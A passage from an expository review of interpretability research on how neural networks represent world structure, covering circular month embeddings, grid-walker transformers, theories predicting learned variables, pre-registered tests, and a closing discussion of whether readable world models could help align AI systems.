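Common methods for learning static embeddings choose word vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix M as closely as possible. The best choice depends on the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector with a large eigenvalue becomes one axis of the embedding, and a word's coordinate on that axis is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

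The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry. For the calendar, it means that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them, so January and March are associated as strongly as June and August. A small example with made-up numbers for the four seasons shows what follows:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
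| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Both are waves that go up and down once a year, one a season behind the other. If we use them as axes, spring lies in the direction (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1), and the seasons form a circle in the right order. The faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so it matters less.

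The same happens for any number of equally spaced months or dates. With translation symmetry, shifting a list by one month and then multiplying it by M gives the same result as multiplying first and then shifting. Shifting a wave keeps its frequency the same, and multiplying it by M changes its height but not its frequency.

In real text, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. They measure time so that the year runs from −1 to 1, and write σ for how slowly the association fades. A date x then has the coordinates a₁cos(k₁x), a₁sin(k₁x), a₂cos(k₂x), a₂sin(k₂x) and so on, up to a common factor, with

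aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)) and kₙ = πn

For σ = 1, the first amplitude is a₁ = √(2 / (1 + π²)), or about 0.43. The next is a₂ = √(2 / (1 + 4π²)), or about 0.22, and a₃ is about 0.15. The variation along an axis is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the yearly wave accounts for about 59% of the total and the half-yearly wave for 16%. A plot of the two strongest axes therefore shows a circle. A third axis adds the half-yearly wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

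Years do not repeat, so the first and last year of a period are not neighbours. The formula for aₙ stays the same, but the frequencies change because the period has two ends. For σ = 1, the two lowest are about 2.03 and 3.29, compared with 3.14 and 6.28 for the calendar. The slowest wave completes about two thirds of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next completes about one. Plotting these two waves against each other gives a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

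This geometry also explains why linear probes can read dates and coordinates so easily. On the scale from −1 to 1, a straight line is a sum of waves:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A linear probe can add up waves in this way, so it can recover a year or a latitude even though no single direction represents it. The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, and each further wave improves the estimate slightly, until ten waves give 0.94. Static embeddings contain the same waves, which fits their success as a control for probes of language models.

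### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. Much as predicted, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled curve. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion parameters, had very similar shapes. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts that coordinates on the strongest axes change gradually across the map. This held for the word embeddings, for Gemma 2 2B and for a related model that produces embeddings of whole texts.

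These comparisons are mostly visual, and the matches are imperfect. "May" was out of place in the static embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma its position improved when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others. Gemma also gave similar activations to years with the same last digits, because it processes numbers digit by digit. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's strongest axis because it mainly separated two-token names from one-token names. The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves right but usually gets their overall size wrong.

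Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, such as "open from May to September". They set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order.

The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Thousands of words depend on the season, so the yearly wave affects a large part of the matrix. The deleted entries are only 144 of 625 million, too few to disturb it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect also requires the embedding to have fewer dimensions than there are words in the vocabulary. With one dimension per word, it could reproduce the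 deleted entries exactly, but with 1,000 dimensions it has to rely on patterns that many words share.

The months therefore form a circle because the season influences the whole vocabulary, and the season is a fact about the world behind the text. This makes word statistics and world models less distinct than people claim in many debates. A network that learned only which words occur together would still arrange the months correctly, but it might not be able to work out which month comes five months after November.

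### Do representations follow the world or the task?

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) changes what a model has to predict while keeping the world the same, which we cannot do with ordinary text. It uses random walks on a square grid. A walker starts at the centre, moves left, right, up or down, and must be at a given endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Small transformers received up to eight moves and had to predict the next one.

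The task had three versions on the same grid. In the first, the walker had to return to the centre. In the second, it had to end four squares to the left or right of the centre. In the third, it had to return to the centre by going around four obstacles.

The walker's position and the number of steps so far are enough to predict everything that will happen, but predicting only the next move takes less information. For the walker that has to return to the centre, the probability of each move depends on how many paths lead home afterwards. If it is two squares to the right of the centre with 12 steps left, it moves left with a probability of 34%, right with 17%, and up or down with 24% each. At the centre, each move has a probability of 25% however many steps are left, so the step count isn't needed to predict the next move. In the version with obstacles, the next-move probabilities are also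 the same at the centre and at the squares two steps to its left and right, although the probabilities of later moves differ.

After the attention step, the networks represented the world. Between 86% and 99% of the variation in the activations was accounted for by x/t, y/t and log t, where x and y are the walker's position and t is the number of steps so far. The networks also represented the three squares that share a next-move prediction differently from one another. The study compared networks trained on different versions using a similarity score that ignores rotations and equals 1 for identical arrangements. Right after attention, the well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97, as high as networks trained on the same version.

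After the MLP, the representations depended on the task. For example, the similarity between a network trained without obstacles and one trained with them fell from 0.82 to 0.43. The activations were now arranged by the likely next move.

Attention produced the shared map by averaging. It gave equal weight to all the moves so far, and each move contributed a vector in its own direction, so the average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted equally well, and probes could read the position from them too, but they mixed position with other information and had no separate stage for it. The data and the task were the same, so the architecture must have caused the difference.

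The result may depend heavily on the choice of world. The walker's position is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and likewise for up and down. A linear readout could compute it directly from the input, so the map would not count as *learned* in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Adding up moves would not work for Othello, where a later move can change the colour of a disc already on the board. The study also did not test the networks on walks unlike those in training.

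### Where the two theories meet

One theory describes belief states, which depend on everything the network has read so far, and the other describes how a set of concepts is arranged, such as the months in a circle.

| | Belief-state geometry | Symmetry theory |
|---|---|---|
| What one has to know | The hidden process and its probabilities | How often words occur together |
| What each point stands for | The beliefs after one sequence of tokens | One word or concept |
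| What it predicts | Which sequences lie close together, and in how many dimensions | The shape of the arrangement and the relative size of its waves |
| Strict derivation for | An ideal predictor | Static word embeddings |
| Main tests | Small transformers on artificial data | Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma models |

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary-looking documents while adding one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions to its activations. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a hidden ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents.

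A linear readout recovered the ideal beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how Gemma had been steered. Most of this performance did not depend on learning the ring, because a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks did equally well up to the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the ring does not help.

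To see how the network arranged the eight states, Jerpelea averaged its activations for each. The averages formed a ring in the right order. However, activations shortly after a change may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea therefore used only the text before the first change. The ring disappeared from the two strongest axes, but a weaker ring remained. It accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, compared with an average of 29% for an arbitrary order of the states. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best. In the control networks, the true order ranked far from the top.

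This is good evidence that how a hidden variable changes over time can shape how a network arranges that variable's values. It does not favour one theory over the other, because the probability of moving between two states on the ring depends only on the distance between them. The same symmetry produces waves and circles in the theory of Karkada and colleagues.

Neither theory explains why a transformer should represent the information linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require linear beliefs, although training tends to produce them. The symmetry theory derives its waves for static embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues have no comparable derivation for how a language model adapts a word's representation to its context.

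Both theories also leave open how a network computes its map. The symmetry theory contains no events, so it has no transition rule. Belief-state geometry has one, the formula for η′, which gives the next belief from the current belief and the new token. But Shai and colleagues (2024) did not test whether their transformer applies it. A transformer can also compute each belief from the whole list of tokens, much as the networks trained on grid walks average all the moves again at every step instead of updating the last position.

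## What a predictive theory would have to deliver

A complete activation log contains everything a network computed, but we can have one without understanding the computation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording measured how large this gap can be by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understand.

### Complete recordings of a known machine

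The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate it exactly. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

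Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording checked whether the methods led towards this description.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Fewer than 400 transistors mattered for some games and not others. These belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, though someone who did not know the chip might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

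Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. They also tested which regions of the chip helped predict later activity in other regions. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

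Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared them with 25 known signals. Some closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This resembles a successful probe, because the variables were real and could be read from the recordings. But knowing that a chip has a clock explains very little about how it runs a game.

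The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of each game, and they note that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Board games and taxi routes come closer to this. Researchers can also set a variable inside a network to a chosen value, which is a more precise test than removing a part. However, Jonas and Kording also observe that they could have tested the right structure fairly easily if they had had a way to guess it. Nanda and colleagues found OthelloGPT's linear representation of the board this way, after thinking to label the discs "mine" and "yours".

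Even a good experiment can support several explanations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a neural network, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. A good theory would supply these predictions.

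### Seven aims and five questions

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to such a theory is complexity rather than opacity. It is hard to work out what the architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule produce together, even though all four are explicit and researchers can record every weight and activation during training.

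They expect a "mechanics" of learning to emerge, which would relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. They want it to be fundamental (derived from the training process itself), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive (covering training, representations and final weights together), intuitive, useful, and humble (explicit about where it breaks down).

For implicit world models, these aims lead to five questions. A theory should answer them from the training data, the architecture and the training method, before anyone records an activation:

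1. Which variables will the network represent?
2. In what geometry will it represent them, and where?
3. How will it update them?
4. When will it use them?
5. When will it fail?

Two papers address the first question directly. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves theorems about when a preference for simple solutions leads a network to learn the variables that generate its data. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out which differences between world states a language model can learn from a given body of text. The table lists both papers with results from earlier sections.

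| Question | Relevant results | Predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables? | Theorems by Zhang and colleagues and by Dalla Riva | Only in idealised settings |
| What geometry, and where? | Belief-state geometry and the symmetry theory | The shape, given a known process or word counts, but not the layer |
| How updated? | TaxiGPT's reuse of its position estimates, and the route-extending weights of a Sokoban agent | No, researchers found both in trained networks |
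| When used? | Edits to OthelloGPT's board, and word grids that models learn from a prompt but often fail to use | No |
| When will it fail? | TaxiGPT's weak position signals, and CodeLlama's errors about removed objects | CodeLlama's errors, once researchers knew the mechanism |

A mechanics of learning might not answer all five. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mostly coarse statistics and to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They also list a theory of natural data as an open problem, because what a network learns depends on the structure of its data.

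### When it pays to represent the variables

A network could represent the variables behind its data or compute each answer directly from the raw input. Zhang and colleagues assume that training favours the simpler solution, and they compare how complex the two are.

In this framework, every variable is +1 or −1. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together. For example, 3z₁ + z₂ has degree 1, and z₁z₂ has degree 2. The complexity of a direct solution is its degree. If a solution first computes a representation, its complexity also includes the degree of that first step.

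For example, take OthelloGPT's labels m (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and t (+1 if Black is to move, −1 if White is) from earlier, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = tm and m = tc, so a network that stores t and either c or m can compute the other.

| Question about the disc | Degree if the network stores t and c | Degree if it stores t and m |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn is it? | 1 | 1 |
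| Is the disc mine? | 2 | 1 |
| Is the disc black? | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

If all three questions matter equally, neither choice has a lower degree overall. But predicting moves requires the second answer much more often than the third, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are "mine". A preference for low degree therefore favours storing m, as OthelloGPT does.

The theorems make this reasoning general. For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through a representation, so there is no pressure to learn a representation. With many tasks in a world of d variables, a shared representation is simpler overall once it lowers the total degree across all tasks by more than d². For ten variables, lowering the degree of 101 tasks by one each would be enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction amounts to a very large number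 of tasks.

This does not determine which representation the network will learn. If every possible task is equally likely, all representations that keep the necessary information are equally efficient on average. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the original variables are even slightly more common, the most efficient representation recovers those variables exactly, apart from possible changes in their order and swaps of +1 and −1. The proof applies in the limit of infinitely many tasks.

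What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can fit the curve x² closely within the range of its training data but go badly wrong outside it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of these units with units that compute x or x², the networks extrapolated polynomials much better. A transformer with a similar change made smaller errors when predicting how objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes would move and collide.

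The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- Each world state produces exactly one input. Othello violates this, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.
- Every combination of values can occur, whereas many arrangements of discs cannot arise in an Othello game.
- Some tasks have a single hidden variable as their answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary.
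- Training finds the solution with the lowest degree. Simon and colleagues regard it as an open question whether networks minimise any precise measure of complexity.

The theorems also recover whichever variables make the common tasks simple. If Othello's rules had depended mainly on whether discs were black or white, the same argument would have favoured c. To predict a network's variables this way, a researcher must already have candidate variables and a good idea of how the tasks depend on them.

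### Which differences a text can teach

Dalla Riva starts from a finite set of world states and looks at how each one affects the next word. Training on a corpus does not push a network to distinguish two states if they lead to the same next-word probabilities in practically every context in the corpus. This criterion resembles Myhill and Nerode's test for whether two histories lead to the same state.

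Let W be the world state, C the context, Y the next word, and X the network's code for the state. Several states may share a code. The lowest average prediction error the network can reach is

L = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if one knew the exact state. The second is the information about the next word that the network loses by merging states. It is zero if and only if the network merges only states that have the same next-word distribution in the corpus.

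Suppose two states are equally likely and lead to identical text in 99% of contexts. In the other 1%, the next word is either "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. A network that merges the states can do no better in those contexts than give "yes" a probability of 0.5. This raises its expected loss by 0.53 bits in those contexts, but by only about 0.005 bits per word on average, so a network biased towards simplicity may well merge them. If users later ask about the difference so often that half of all contexts depend on it, the average increase becomes 0.27 bits per word.

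Dalla Riva predicts two kinds of failure on this basis. Networks should tend to lose distinctions that improve their predictions only slightly, and even a network that is optimal for its training text can fail when its users need distinctions that predicting the text did not require. Prompting cannot recover a missing distinction if the weights respond identically to both states after every possible prompt. Models can still learn new word grids from a prompt, because fixed weights can respond differently to different walks.

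Dalla Riva treated languages as the world states in calculations on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. As the set of contexts grew, the number of distinguishable groups rose from one to five, and the extra error matched the formula. Because the formula is an exact identity, the match confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about larger language models.

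The result assumes fixed weights and the best possible use of the code, and does not show that ordinary training reaches this optimum. Dalla Riva also defines the code by the network's outputs, so a lookup table that gave different predictions for different states would qualify. The theory can therefore predict which distinctions a network should preserve, but not whether its activations contain the kind of readable model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require.

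### Why the training data may not determine the rule

Knowing which variables a network represents does not settle how it updates them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) treats these as separate problems, using a simple world in which

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B a(t) + noise

Suppose the next state is A z(t) + B a(t) plus noise, where z is the state, a is the action, and A and B are single numbers. If A = 0.5, B = 0.4 and the agent always chooses an action equal to the current state, the next state is 0.9 z(t) plus noise. A world with A = 0.9 and B = 0, where actions do nothing, would produce the same data. To learn what actions do, a network needs examples of different actions in the same state.

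An agent's behaviour can also determine whether a network learns the state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a method that learns representations without labels. The paper's conditions for recovering the state held when a simulated robot arm made a kind of random movement, but not when the same arm pursued goals, because the goal-directed data covered a much narrower range of states.

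Similarly, taxi networks trained on random walks located intersections far more reliably than those trained on shortest paths. The LeJEPA theory does not cover next-token transformers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests a rule that researchers could test on other worlds.

To predict failures, researchers need to know how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes to infer this from the network's activations on familiar inputs. Researchers need not identify the exact causal mechanism, since activations may contain traces of the rule a network follows even if they do not show how the network carries it out.

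Researchers can also use such predictions to decide between interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers gender errors in machine translation. A system might represent gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations may hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they lead to different predictions about unfamiliar sentences.

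### Predictions that failed

Researchers usually explain a network's representation after they have found it, which makes it hard to tell a real theory from an explanation that merely fits the results. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers record a prediction, and what would count as a failure, before running the experiment.

A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 used this approach to test a simple answer to the first question. Its author proposed that a transformer's residual stream contains a variable if and only if the network needs that variable to predict the next token.

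The author trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data: Othello games, music by Bach, city routes, aircraft flights, sequences of permutations, maze paths, and web server request logs. For comparison, the author trained other networks on the same data with the tokens shuffled, either within each sequence or across the whole dataset. The tests combined probes, ablation of individual layers, and activation transplants. In a transplant, activations from one sequence replace those in another, and the researcher checks whether the network's predictions change to match.

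These controls helped to rule out simpler explanations. For the city routes, about 0.74 of the 0.94 improvement from transplants was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer had processed anything. Most of the improvement therefore came from which intersections tend to occur together, even though both the probes and the transplants had seemed to reveal a map.

The author published predictions about the maze and server-log networks before training them. In a maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that training the network would raise a probe's accuracy in identifying the starting cell by at most 0.10. The actual gain was 0.15, from 0.05 on an untrained network to 0.20 on the trained one.

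The author then weakened the rule by proposing that attention also carries forward items from fixed places in the input, whether or not they are useful. The table shows what the weaker rule implied for the server logs, and the result for mazes.

| Variable | Prediction | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of a maze | Absent (at most 0.10) | 0.15 |
| Size of the first request in a session | Present (at least 0.10) | 0.17 |
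| Number of large responses so far | Absent (at most 0.10) | 0.29 |

The prediction about the first request succeeded, but the one about the running count failed. The count tends to rise during a session, so the probe might have detected only the position in the sequence. The gain was still 0.22 after controlling for position.

The study is weaker evidence about world models in general. It did not test whether the maze and server networks had learned to produce valid sequences, and the reported prediction error was about the same for real and shuffled data, which would be odd if they had learned the order of events. The running count may also have been useful, since a visitor who has received many large files may be more likely to request another. The study gives the weakened rule only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

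Pre-registration at least made clear that the original rule had failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that a claim that misses a threshold fixed in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". In the forum study, the rule was weakened openly, and the new version was then tested on fresh data.

Other interpretability researchers have begun to report failures in this way. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes two failures. In one, the prediction was that a circuit found with one kind of intervention would explain a network's behaviour much less well under another kind. For the prediction to succeed, the circuit's score had to be at least 0.85 under the first kind and fall by at least 0.25 under the second, and this had to hold in both directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the outcome of every pre-registered prediction and labels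 any claim formulated after the result was known.

Publishing a prediction does not guarantee a good test, because the researcher chooses the variable and the threshold and could pick a prediction that is almost certain to succeed. Predictions are most useful where theories clearly disagree. For example, Shai and colleagues counted dimensions to test whether a network represented separate beliefs or a joint one.

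### Would a readable world model be enough for alignment?

A theory that predicted which concepts an AI system forms would be relevant to one proposal for AI safety. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people could make an advanced AI system pursue the goals they intend (align it) if they could fully read and edit its world model, even if they couldn't read its plans or values.

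The argument's premise is that people care about abstract things, such as human welfare, but training usually rewards something easier to measure. If developers could find the right concept inside the world model, they could train the system to pursue it directly. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new decision-making component on top of it or write one by hand. Possible targets include human values, doing what an instruction was meant to achieve, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from people.

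Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which concepts such as "tree" reflect the structure of the world, so different minds, including artificial ones, will converge on them. Ruthenis also expects the concepts in a world model to share one format, because many parts of the system have to use them. Researchers could then decode the format once instead of interpreting each concept separately.

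Current language models offer some evidence against a single shared format. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention it when the topic was Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet found these models' unified world model, or that one forms only in more capable systems. Models also learn word grids from a prompt but often cannot use them for another task, which raises a similar doubt.

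A commenter on the essay objected that there are many ways to divide up the same world. People, for instance, can be grouped by profession or by ethnicity. An AI system might contain several concepts that roughly match one human concept, and none that match others. Since training affects which concepts form, developers could not rely on interpretability alone to find a good goal in a finished system. They would also have to influence how the system learned its concepts.

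Ruthenis agreed that a system would learn only the abstractions it had a use for, and that "human values" might be too muddled a target. But Ruthenis expected corrigibility and the other targets to be more definite, and pointed out that the essay assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis. So the disagreement is mainly about whether that hypothesis is true.

The evidence that different networks converge on similar representations is mixed. Simon and colleagues review findings that representations become more alike as networks grow and improve, even between image models and text models, but they note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

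The formal results support part of the objection. In Zhang and colleagues' theorems, the recovered variables depend on which tasks are common, and in Dalla Riva's analysis, the useful distinctions depend on the corpus. Systems trained on similar data and tasks could still converge. But most verified world models concern things like discs and intersections, which are much easier to define than corrigibility. Another commenter likewise expected interpretable concepts of chairs but not of human values.

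In 2025, Ruthenis proposed building a readable world model instead of extracting one from a network. The plan in *Research Agenda* is to compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language that people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis expects this description to define complex concepts through simple steps, because the world has that structure. This would avoid having to decode an unknown geometry, but it still depends on natural abstractions.

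The plan requires solving three problems. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed for only one of them, learning an abstraction from examples of its parts. Another, recognising the same abstraction in different data, has no formal description yet. Work has barely begun on the third, dividing raw data into suitable examples automatically.
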